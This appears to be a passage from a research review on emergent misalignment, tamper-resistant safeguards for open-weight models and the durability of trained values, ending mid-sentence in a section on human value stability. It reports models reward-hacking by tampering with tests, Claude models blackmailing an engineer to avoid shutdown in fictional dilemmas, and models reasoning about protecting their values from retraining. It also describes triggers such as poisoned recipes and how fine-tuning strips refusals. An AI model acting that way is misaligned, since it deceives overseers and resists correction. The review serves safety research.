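In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the requested-code experiment with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misbehaviour on the usual questions. When they reworded the questions to resemble the training data, adding that the user was preparing materials for a class and had legitimate purposes, misaligned answers rose to 7.1 per cent on average. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3 per cent, so the finding rests on one model. Still, in GPT-4.1 the stated reason for requesting the code seems to have confined the change to certain settings without fully preventing it.

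### Number sequences, answer formats and a base model

Training data can cause this change without containing anything a reader would recognise as harmful. Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o continue sequences of numbers under an instruction to be "evil and misaligned", then deleted the instruction and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4o on the 14,927 resulting sequences. Numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, appeared often in the sequences. The new model also gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, especially when the questions had the same format as the number tasks. Models trained on sequences generated without the instruction, or under an instruction to be helpful, gave few or no such answers.

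Later work found that many other kinds of training data can have the same effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, used wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) starts from an earlier observation that mathematics problems with invalid solutions can have the same effect, and finds that training a model against its own beliefs can induce misalignment.

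Models trained on insecure code are also sensitive to format. When asked to answer as a Python string, which made their replies look like their training data, all of them gave misaligned answers more often, including some that had seemed unaffected. For GPT-4o, Dubiński and colleagues put the rise at 20 to 65 per cent. A figure for emergent misalignment therefore means little without the wording of the questions used to measure it.

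Betley and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning weakens the safety training that a developer added late and so reveals worse behaviour underneath. They used the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model, which had pretraining but no post-training. After training on code, it answered every question with more code, so they set each question inside a small web-programming task. Base models trained on insecure code often gave misaligned answers, while those trained on secure code did not. The base models trained on insecure code also gave misaligned answers more often than the post-trained version did, although Betley and colleagues warn that in this setting it is hard to tell a malicious answer from code that is only insecure.

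So the effect can occur even in a model with no safety training to lose. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. After training on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. When they instead used reinforcement learning on a reasoning model, the version without safety training became more misaligned than the one with it. Existing safety training may therefore help a little under reinforcement learning but not under fine-tuning.

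### The persona account

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues examined what fine-tuning on bad data had changed inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into components (2.1 million in this case), few of which are active at any moment. They compared each component's activity before and after the fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 that had increased most. They then strengthened each of these in the original model and weakened it in the misaligned models, to see which changed behaviour in both directions.

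Of the ten components that stood out, the most powerful was most active on the speech of morally questionable characters in ordinary pretraining text, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several others related to sarcasm and satirical bad advice. Strengthening the toxic persona component made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. The component also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

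In pretraining, a model learns to continue the words of many kinds of people, including cruel and reckless ones. One explanation for the general change in behaviour is that training on bad answers strengthens a character who would give them, because that is an efficient way to make those answers more likely. The character would also bring opinions on other matters. Some reasoning models mentioned such a character in the working they wrote before answering. After OpenAI's o3-mini was rewarded for wrong answers, its working sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona, where the original model had often mentioned its role as ChatGPT.

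Training on insecure code may change a model's behaviour in general, rather than only teaching it to write bad code, because the broad solution is more stable and fits the training data better, according to an explanation summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026). Different fine-tuned models may also share some of the machinery behind the bad behaviour. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the attention heads (the parts of a model that carry information between words) involved in that behaviour, and three of the five highest-ranked locations recurred in every fine-tuned model it examined.

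Components found by comparing a model before and after training might be by-products of the change rather than the means by which it happens. To address this, Nadaf first found the structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model whose internal state at each layer is a list of 5,120 numbers. The model read identical answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the answers were the same, the difference in internal state reflected who the speaker was supposed to be. Across four unrelated topics, these differences lay largely in the same few directions, which together form a subspace.

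Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing that subspace from its internal state at every step. If *h* is the state and the columns of *V* are perpendicular directions of unit length that span the subspace, the operation is

$$h' = h - VV^{\top}h$$

The second term is the part of the state that lies in the subspace, so *h′* is the rest of the state. Nadaf also did the reverse, adding the subspace to a model that had received no bad training.

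| Version of the model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the persona subspace blocked | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned with a random subspace of equal size blocked | 27.5% |
| Not fine-tuned, persona subspace added at the highest usable strength | 45.4% |
| Not fine-tuned, random direction added | none |

This is the best causal evidence for the persona account, since Nadaf fixed the subspace before any bad training. A serious weakness is that blocking the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to 0. Blocking may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character, in which case it avoided general corruption because it learned almost nothing bad.

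Timing also mattered. Removing the subspace from a model that had already become misaligned eliminated only 36 per cent of its misaligned answers, and three later attempts to edit the disposition out of the weights failed. When Nadaf fine-tuned this model on the original code data, requested insecure code produced at least as many misaligned answers as unrequested insecure code (4.5 to 8.0 per cent, against 1.8 to 5.2). The contrast that gave rise to the theory of intent therefore did not appear in the behaviour of this fairly small model.

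### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that the model turns into an evil character. They took 822 ordinary user prompts that a model could answer harmfully and measured how far each lay from the centre of the training data in the original model's internal representations. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the centre tended to get worse answers. Across twelve combinations of model and data, the rank correlation between distance and "evilness" averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation.

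If training changed a model's whole character, the change should appear everywhere to a similar degree. Li and colleagues checked what that looks like by instructing models to be evil without fine-tuning them, and found no consistent relation between misaligned answers and distance. They also rewrote training data in a different form, for example bad medical advice as program code, and the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. They then took the internal direction associated with misbehaviour in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent, whereas they should have fallen if all these models shared one evil persona.

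This rules out the simplest version of the persona account, in which one character takes over completely. It is weaker evidence against a more modest version, in which training strengthens a bad character mainly in settings that resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues favour a similar view, and it fits the format results reasonably well. It would also explain why Nadaf found a shared structure among models trained on three kinds of bad advice, while Li and colleagues found little in common between advice and code.

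### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein made the largest attempt to reproduce the insecure-code result. They trained twelve open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on secure and on insecure code, and had each complete 240 sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A model counted as affected only if its insecure version scored significantly worse than its secure version. They trained each model twice. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the twelve open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it both times, and three more showed it once. Larger models were affected more, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity.

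Those low numbers come from training on insecure code. When the same researchers used reckless medical advice instead, all twelve models became misaligned on the same test. This is partly unsurprising, because some of the test's sentences concern safety and harm, which the medical data addressed directly. Still, "two in twelve" is the result for one rather weak set of training data, so it shouldn't be taken as the general frequency of the effect.

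The more practical dispute is whether a developer can avoid the effect by stopping training early. Betley and colleagues doubted it. When they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, it began to learn insecure code before its answers to other questions got worse at around 40 steps. But its coding kept changing after that point, and they concluded that the skill and the misbehaviour did not separate cleanly enough for early stopping to work.

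Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training and looked for the last one without significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs where the model became misaligned, that copy had already learned at least 90 per cent of the task. OpenAI's service gave them no intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they greatly slowed its training instead. This removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the skill.

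Early stopping probably does help with code, but there are three reasons for caution. A copy passed if its decline was not statistically significant, and such a test can miss a small decline. Under hostile prompts, the early-stopped copy of Qwen3-235B behaved about as badly as the fully trained one. And with medical advice, misalignment appeared so early that no run could avoid it while keeping 90 per cent of the task performance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with risky financial advice. Models that fitted the data better were generally more misaligned, and changing the learning-rate schedule did not produce a model that had learned as much and behaved notably better.

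Much of this disagreement may come from the measuring instrument. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, replaced the handful of open questions with 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of behaviour, among them deception, discrimination, flattery of the user and hostility to humans. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen data sets and left out any test item from the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, with rate *r* before training and *r′* after, they calculated

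$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

The score is the increase in the rate of bad behaviour after training, divided by the largest increase possible. If a model deceived in 60 per cent of cases before training and 77 per cent after, the score would be 0.17 divided by 0.40, or about 0.43.

Averaged over all data sets and behaviours, the scores ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear link to model size. That need not contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, whose models were consistently affected only above 200 billion weights, because the largest model here had 70 billion. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may account for part of its score. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and training it with LoRA left a large part of it untouched, so its near-zero score may reflect ineffective training more than resistance to misalignment.

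The original eight questions still gave a decent idea of how much a model had changed overall, but they were much worse at showing what had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a score of zero on the original questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. Some of the models that earlier studies recorded as unaffected may therefore have changed in ways that nobody had tested. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so the individual scores are less certain than the general pattern.

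### Reversing the change, and hiding it

A small amount of further training on good data removes most of the visible misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it on secure code. After 120 examples of secure code, 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Using the same amount of correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to programming, lowered the figure to 0.5 per cent. The model given health advice remained more inclined to write insecure code, so the general misalignment seems to have been easier to remove than the coding habit that produced it.

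A developer who discovers the fault can repair it in minutes, whereas no employer could reform a corrupted workforce that quickly. But, as with restored refusals, good behaviour that returns this quickly may be just as easy to remove again. OpenAI has also tested how far a model can resist the effect in the first place.

The repair may also be less complete than it looks. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. GPT-4o then passed the standard questions, but 0.41 per cent of its answers were still misaligned when it was asked to answer as a Python string. Mixing good and bad data from the start left much more misalignment. With 20 per cent insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o looked almost perfectly behaved on plain questions, but 22.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when it was asked to use the Python format.

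They showed the same thing with recipes. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on a collection in which a fifth of the recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were sound. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, but never to a user bored on a road trip. A tester who did not know about the poisoned fish dishes would have little reason to try a prompt about fishing.

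### Cheating in a developer's own training

The researchers described so far chose bad data on purpose, but reward hacking can cause the same change without anyone intending it. During reinforcement learning, a model sometimes finds a way to satisfy the automatic checker without doing the task, such as by tampering with the tests for its code, and training then strengthens the cheating.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied this in the kind of training that Anthropic uses for its own models. According to Dubiński and colleagues, models that had learned to cheat became more broadly misaligned. Ordinary safety training on conversations then removed the misbehaviour from tests that resembled conversations. Up to 70 per cent of it remained on tests where the model acted as an agent, and a developer who used only the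 conversational tests would have missed it.

Training a model to cheat does not always produce this effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also trained a model that cheated on real coding problems, and it scored zero on their test of broad misalignment. However, it did become more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight.

MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend a remedy that follows from the idea of perceived intent. During training, they told the model that cheating was allowed, so a model that cheated was following instructions and not betraying anyone. This technique, called inoculation prompting, reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. Dubiński and colleagues found in smaller experiments that the permission can itself trigger misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly when instructed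 to. When they later gave it the same instruction with unrelated questions, between 11.6 and 21.6 per cent of its answers were misaligned, depending on whether the training answers had come from GPT-4.1 itself or from another model. Their experiments were closer to ordinary fine-tuning than to Anthropic's reinforcement learning, so the danger may be smaller in practice.

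## Attempts to make a model's values survive further training

Developers have good reason to want a model's behaviour to survive further training. Someone may download the weights and train the model to do harm, a customer may accidentally weaken its refusals, and the developer's own later training may erode the effects of earlier training. Some researchers have tried to improve the tamper resistance of particular safeguards, meaning how well they survive deliberate changes to a model's weights or internal activity. Others have tried to give a model general dispositions that later training disturbs less.

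### Training against simulated tampering

Whoever holds a model's weights can leave out any defence that works during fine-tuning, such as mixing refusals into the training data or protecting the first few words of a reply. A developer who releases the weights therefore has to build in protection beforehand. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, do this by simulating attacks, a method they call TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). The developer makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy towards harm for 64 steps, and measures how harmful it has become. The developer then adjusts the original weights in the direction that would have made the copy less harmful, and repeats this up to 750 times with different simulated attackers.

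In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{tamper}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]\;+\;\lambda_2\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

attack(θ) is the model's weights after simulated tampering, and 𝔼 is an average over the simulated attackers. The penalty *L*<sub>tamper</sub> is high when the tampered copy is harmful, *L*<sub>retain</sub> is high when the model loses ordinary ability, and the two λs set how much each penalty counts. The ordinary fine-tuning formula has no term for how the model behaved before, whereas this one has a term for how it will behave after somebody else has trained it.

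The choice of penalty made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to make the attacker's training go as badly as possible, it learned to disrupt the first few steps, but the attacker quickly recovered. Training the model to be as uncertain as possible about dangerous text after an attack worked better, and the uncertainty eventually held for every step of the simulated attacks.

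They tested TAR mainly on suppressing knowledge, using multiple-choice questions as a proxy for expertise useful in making weapons. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 70.5 per cent of the biology questions correctly. RMU, an earlier method of suppressing such knowledge, lowered this to 31.2 per cent, but fine-tuning raised it again to an average of 64.9 per cent. With TAR, the score was 28.1 per cent before fine-tuning and an average of 35.2 per cent after it, across 26 attacks. TAR also lowered the model's score on unrelated subjects, from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent.

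TAR did much less for refusals. After fine-tuning, harmful prompts still succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary model, and the quality of the model's conversation fell from 8.1 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale. Perhaps this is because removing refusals may require little more than changing how the model starts a reply, whereas recovering suppressed knowledge requires the model to produce correct facts.

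### One test for 21 open models

Researchers who invent a defence usually choose the attacks they test it on, which makes their results hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Two used only harmless training data, six used harmful data, and one altered the model's internal activity without changing its weights. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had strengthened against tampering, one of them with TAR.

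For each pairing of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings and kept the one that did the most harm without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth. This limit matters because heavy fine-tuning can produce a model that agrees to everything but can do very little. When they removed the limit, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's score from 59 to 18 per cent.

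Replies to harmful requests were rated from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models were no safer in a smaller set of trials, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93.

The worst case is the right figure when someone owns the weights and can keep trying. For a company whose customers fine-tune for ordinary purposes, the results with harmless data are more relevant. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after training on harmless data, and a version with a defence called CRL averaged 0.26. CRL made no difference under malicious training.

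TAR lowered Llama's worst-case harmfulness rating from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any tampering, the TAR version scored about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, against about 45 per cent for ordinary Llama. Eight points of this loss came from ignoring the requested answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. Since the harmfulness rating depends partly on how specific and convincing a reply is, some of TAR's apparent protection may only reflect the model's reduced ability.

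Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks without ruining the model. They then tuned two of the defences against a deliberately weak attack. One of these, Booster, cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, neither defence brought any model's harmfulness below 0.82. So a defence of this sort may stop a careless customer or a half-hearted attacker, but not a determined owner. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say they think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a defence can at most make the work burdensome.

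### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

The models in TamperBench had the knowledge to help with harmful requests but had learned to decline. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models without that knowledge. They reasoned that fine-tuning is good at bringing out what a model has already learned, but that an attacker must teach the model from scratch any knowledge it never had.

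O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text about dangerous biology. A list of key terms picked out suspect documents, about 8 per cent of the pretraining text. The strict filter discarded all of them. A milder version did the same for most of pretraining, but in the final stage a small classifier checked the suspect documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

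The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing subject matter, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of that subject matter, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a well-regarded safeguard that developers add after pretraining.

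O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that filtering has limits. An attack of ten thousand fine-tuning steps took only about 17 hours on two processors. They think good data would be the greater obstacle, because the documents and questions they used had cost their makers more than $200,000. A filtered model can also still use dangerous information that somebody includes in a prompt. They tried to strengthen the effect by teaching the model false biology, using versions of the attack documents that Claude had rewritten to contain errors. This added nothing convincing to filtering alone, and often raised the model's score on the questions it was supposed to fail.

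In October 2026 Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, challenged the reasoning behind the method. They argue that a model's ignorance on the day of release cannot by itself guarantee that it will learn slowly afterwards, and they prove it with a very small model. The input *X* is always 1 or −1, and the right answer is *X* itself. The model answers *aX*, where *a* is its only weight, and the developer releases it with *a* = 0. It then answers 0 to everything, so its output contains no information at all about the right answer. The training penalty is

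$$L(a)=\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$$

The slope of this penalty at *a* = 0 is −1. A single update with a step size of 1 therefore moves *a* to 1, and the model is right every time.

Rosati and colleagues also retested the models from *Deep Ignorance*. A network's weights can be written in many ways that give exactly the same outputs but respond differently to training. When they rewrote the filtered model's weights in another of these ways, it learned the training questions about as well as the unfiltered model did. When they rewrote the unfiltered model's weights instead, it learned more slowly than the filtered one, although its training data had included all the dangerous text. They suggest that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance after accounting for how the weights are written.

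That suggestion goes further than their evidence. They stopped after 293 updates, compared with up to 10,000 in the original work, and ran each condition only three times. On questions left out of the fine-tuning, the rewritten filtered model still scored six points lower than the unfiltered one. They describe the result as a limit on what filtering can guarantee and say filtering may still be useful. Someone now needs to repeat the original long runs against an attacker who knows about the weakness.

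Even if filtering holds up, it does little for a model's values. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering lasts when it covers a whole field of science, but not when it targets a propensity such as toxicity or willingness to answer harmful requests. Cruelty and deceit run through novels, news and history, and a developer probably could not remove them and still have a model that understands people. A model that knows no dangerous virology cannot supply it to whoever controls the model, but this ignorance gives it no reason to refuse anything else.

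### Rewarding good traits

Emergent misalignment shows that bad behaviour can spread from narrow training. In the OpenAI study *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues asked whether good behaviour can spread in the same way and whether it lasts. They listed fifteen traits, including honesty, admitting uncertainty, avoiding needless risk and remaining open to correction. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested each trait in twelve fields, such as medicine, law and engineering. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one model on a mix of 5 per cent these conversations and 95 per cent the usual material. A comparison model had the same amount of training on the usual material alone.

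The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests built independently of those conversations, by 9.1 percentage points on average. Another version, whose extra conversations all concerned health, improved on 17 of 19 tests, including tests of cheating on code and of deception. The reward seems to have mattered more than the subject matter. When the team kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of the ten tests they checked showed a significant gain. A small drawback was that the model refused 2.7 per cent of everyday requests, up from 1.5 per cent.

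The researchers first used prompts to measure persistence, meaning how much good behaviour remains after prompting or training that pushes against it. An instruction to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the comparison model's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the trait-trained model's score only from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models improved by about the same amount when instructed to be careful and helpful, so the training had not just made the model less responsive to instructions in general.

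They then fine-tuned the model on inaccurate and unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far its scores fell, alongside the scores of a comparison model given the same fine-tuning.

| Test | Fall in comparison model | Fall in trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's own goals and conduct | 0.46 | 0.07 |
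| Following OpenAI's published rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The difference on general misalignment is large, but Jagadeesh and colleagues point out a serious weakness in the comparison. For this test they used a comparison model that had received no reinforcement learning, instead of the original one, which had received the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning. A large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might make a model's behaviour harder to change, so the fifteen traits could have had little to do with the result. Repeating the test with the original comparison model would do much to settle the question.

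Judging by its medical scores, the trait-trained model still learned most of the bad medicine it was taught, and the protection appeared mainly in subjects the fine-tuning did not touch. A controller who wants bad medical advice can therefore still get it from a model that behaves well enough elsewhere to pass a general inspection. Resistance to emergent misalignment could even help that controller by making the harmful training harder to notice.

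OpenAI's list of traits includes openness to correction, so OpenAI, like Anthropic, wants values that last but that it can still change. Some models have already reasoned about protecting their values from retraining, and a developer who makes values more persistent has to avoid encouraging such reasoning.

### Values from the first day of pretraining

All the training in OpenAI's study came after pretraining had formed the range of characters the model could play. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to put the desired character into that range from the beginning. They wrote a constitution and had another model write short first-person comments on about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Each comment assessed the document up to that point against the constitution. The annotated text was half harmful and half harmless. The comments averaged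 53 tokens and added only about half a per cent to the training text.

Minder and colleagues pretrained models with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. The comments appeared throughout pretraining for some models, only near the end for one, and never for the others. The researchers then gave every model the same post-training, which taught the assistant to answer in the voice of the comments.

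The models trained on the comments from the beginning chose answers that fitted the constitution more often than the other models did. They also chose fewer risky options in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. The researchers inferred from these choices how each model ranked sixteen values. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest in the early models, while learning and creativity ranked highest in the others. On the dilemmas, the advantage of early comments over late ones was about 4 points in a smaller model and 19 in the larger one.

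There is some evidence that these values came from pretraining. In one experiment, Minder and colleagues removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. A model trained without the comments never cited the missing article. The model trained on the comments from the beginning still cited such articles at 21 per cent of its usual rate.

To see what would last, the researchers trained each finished model on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. Values weakened in every model but remained stronger in those trained on the comments from the beginning. Every model also became more likely to comply with harmful requests, whose success rate rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, with no clear benefit from the early comments. When the researchers mixed 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training into the chemistry material,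 the models largely kept their values, and the success rate of harmful requests stayed at about 2 per cent.

A model can therefore lose its refusals and still rate honest conduct above dishonest conduct when it has to choose. Minder and colleagues found the same pattern when they edited the models directly to suppress refusal. The models no longer resisted harmful requests, but the early models stayed ahead on values.

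The models' values weakened even though the chemistry lessons were not an attempt to change them. The lessons resemble the ordinary working life of an adult in a panel study more than pressure from a controller. Replaying safety examples helps only if the model's owner wants to keep the behaviour. The models were small, and the researchers measured values by the probability a model gave to each option on a list, because models of this size often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. Nobody has yet tested whether values from the start of pretraining survive a long course of reinforcement learning.

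### Elasticity

The durability of early training fits what Ji and colleagues (2025) call elasticity, the tendency of a fine-tuned model to drift back towards its pretraining when trained further. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) summarises the finding: more fine-tuning rapidly erases behaviour from earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from pretraining is far more robust.

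Fine-tuning may displace a model's safety training but leave most of its knowledge in place partly because pretraining uses far more data. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has learned from a million examples in pretraining and a thousand in safety training, and that its new owner adds a thousand more. The new data set is as large as the safety data set but only a thousandth the size of the pretraining data. This comparison is rough, because later examples have much more effect than earlier ones. If they didn't, safety training would achieve nothing.

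The evidence from refusals suggests that tampering with a model trained on human writing does not return it to an underlying human conscience. The pretrained version of Llama gave harmful answers to more than two-thirds of harmful requests, so a model that drifts back towards its pretrained behaviour becomes more likely to answer them. A model learns cruel voices as well as kind ones in pretraining, so the durable part is probably its understanding of how both sorts of people behave. Which sort it speaks as depends largely on later training, which is the part a new owner can most easily replace.

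Elasticity would also preserve bad values as readily as good ones. It favours whoever pretrained the model over whoever acquires it afterwards. Pretraining costs far more than fine-tuning, but a state or company rich enough to pretrain its own model could use the method of Minder and colleagues with any constitution it liked.

Making fine-tuning data look like pretraining data does not seem to be enough to make values as durable as those learned in pretraining. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 invented reports and policy papers that connected AI systems with compassion for animals. The model scored 77 per cent on their test of compassionate reasoning, against 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The comparison slightly favours the documents, because they contained many more relevant words. The advantage disappeared after further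 training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples, none of which argued against compassion for animals.

### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

Anthropic has reported more encouraging results with Claude. In tests with fictional dilemmas, some Claude 4 models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down or sabotaged a rival's work. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1 per cent.

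Kutasov and colleagues then tried conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice. Although these were quite unlike the tests, in which Claude itself has to act, 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of transcripts that closely matched the tests. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the answers was crucial. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, and when the researchers left out that step, bad behaviour rose again to 19 per cent.

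Another method was closer to pretraining. The team trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, none of which were about blackmail. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. To test whether the effect would last, they put four versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning. The versions that had begun with the constitution documents continued to do better than the one that had not.

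The reinforcement learning was itself meant to make the models harmless, so this tested whether the values persist only under favourable conditions. It shows that later training in the same direction builds on the earlier values, but not what happens when later training works against them. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

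Researchers at OpenAI had already found much weaker effects when the later training had nothing to do with safety. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, they trained one copy of a model similar to the company's o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave well. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about AIs that choose to behave badly, and used neither set for a third. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning by reinforcement learning, with no safety training.

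On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models still ranked in the expected order. On more realistic conversations, the model trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, their average scores were indistinguishable. On some tests the documents about bad AIs even led to better behaviour, which the researchers could not explain. Their documents described what AIs did in particular situations, whereas Anthropic's also set out a character and the reasons behind it. This may account for some of the difference in results, but the kind of reinforcement learning that followed seems at least as likely a cause.

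In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, because Kutasov and colleagues searched through many data sets to find a few that worked well, and their first attempt is a good example of the problem Lindsey describes. They show that broad improvement is possible, but Lindsey's remark is probably the better guide to what a developer should expect from a given piece of training.

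Some of their other results support him. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one of the fictional dilemmas when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap.

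## How much adults' values change over the years

Psychologists use panel studies to measure how far ordinary life, with its work, marriages, children and illnesses, changes adults' values.

### Two kinds of stability

Most panels use questionnaires based on Schwartz's ten values. In one, people rate items such as equality from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). In another, they read short descriptions of people, such as a woman who likes surprises, and rate how similar each person is to them. In a third method, they pick the most and least important values from each of several short lists. Because people tend to rate almost every value as important, researchers usually subtract a person's average rating from each of their ratings. The resulting score shows how much a value matters to someone compared with their other values.

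*The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues) distinguishes two ways to measure change in people's value scores. Rank-order stability is the correlation between people's scores at two times. It is high when those who care more than others about tradition, for example, still do so later. Mean-level change is a rise or fall in the group's average. Suppose three people score 2, 3 and 4 for security, and a year later each scores one point more. The average has risen from 3 to 4, but the correlation is 1. If the first and third people had swapped scores instead, the average would have stayed at 3 and the correlation would be −1.

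An employer can use the average to see whether the staff as a whole are becoming more obedient, and the correlation to see whether people hired for their values still stand out years later.

### Four years and twelve years

Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, questioned 270 people aged 20 to 28 three times, at four-year intervals. Correlations between earlier and later scores on the ten values averaged 0.69 over the first interval and 0.77 over the second. On average, conservation, self-transcendence and power became more important to the group and achievement less important.

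A correlation of 0.77 is high, but it leaves room for a fair amount of movement. Take someone who scores one standard deviation above average on a value, which is higher than about 84 per cent of people. If scores follow a normal distribution, people who start there will on average be 0.77 standard deviations above the mean four years later. Their scores will spread around that point with a standard deviation of

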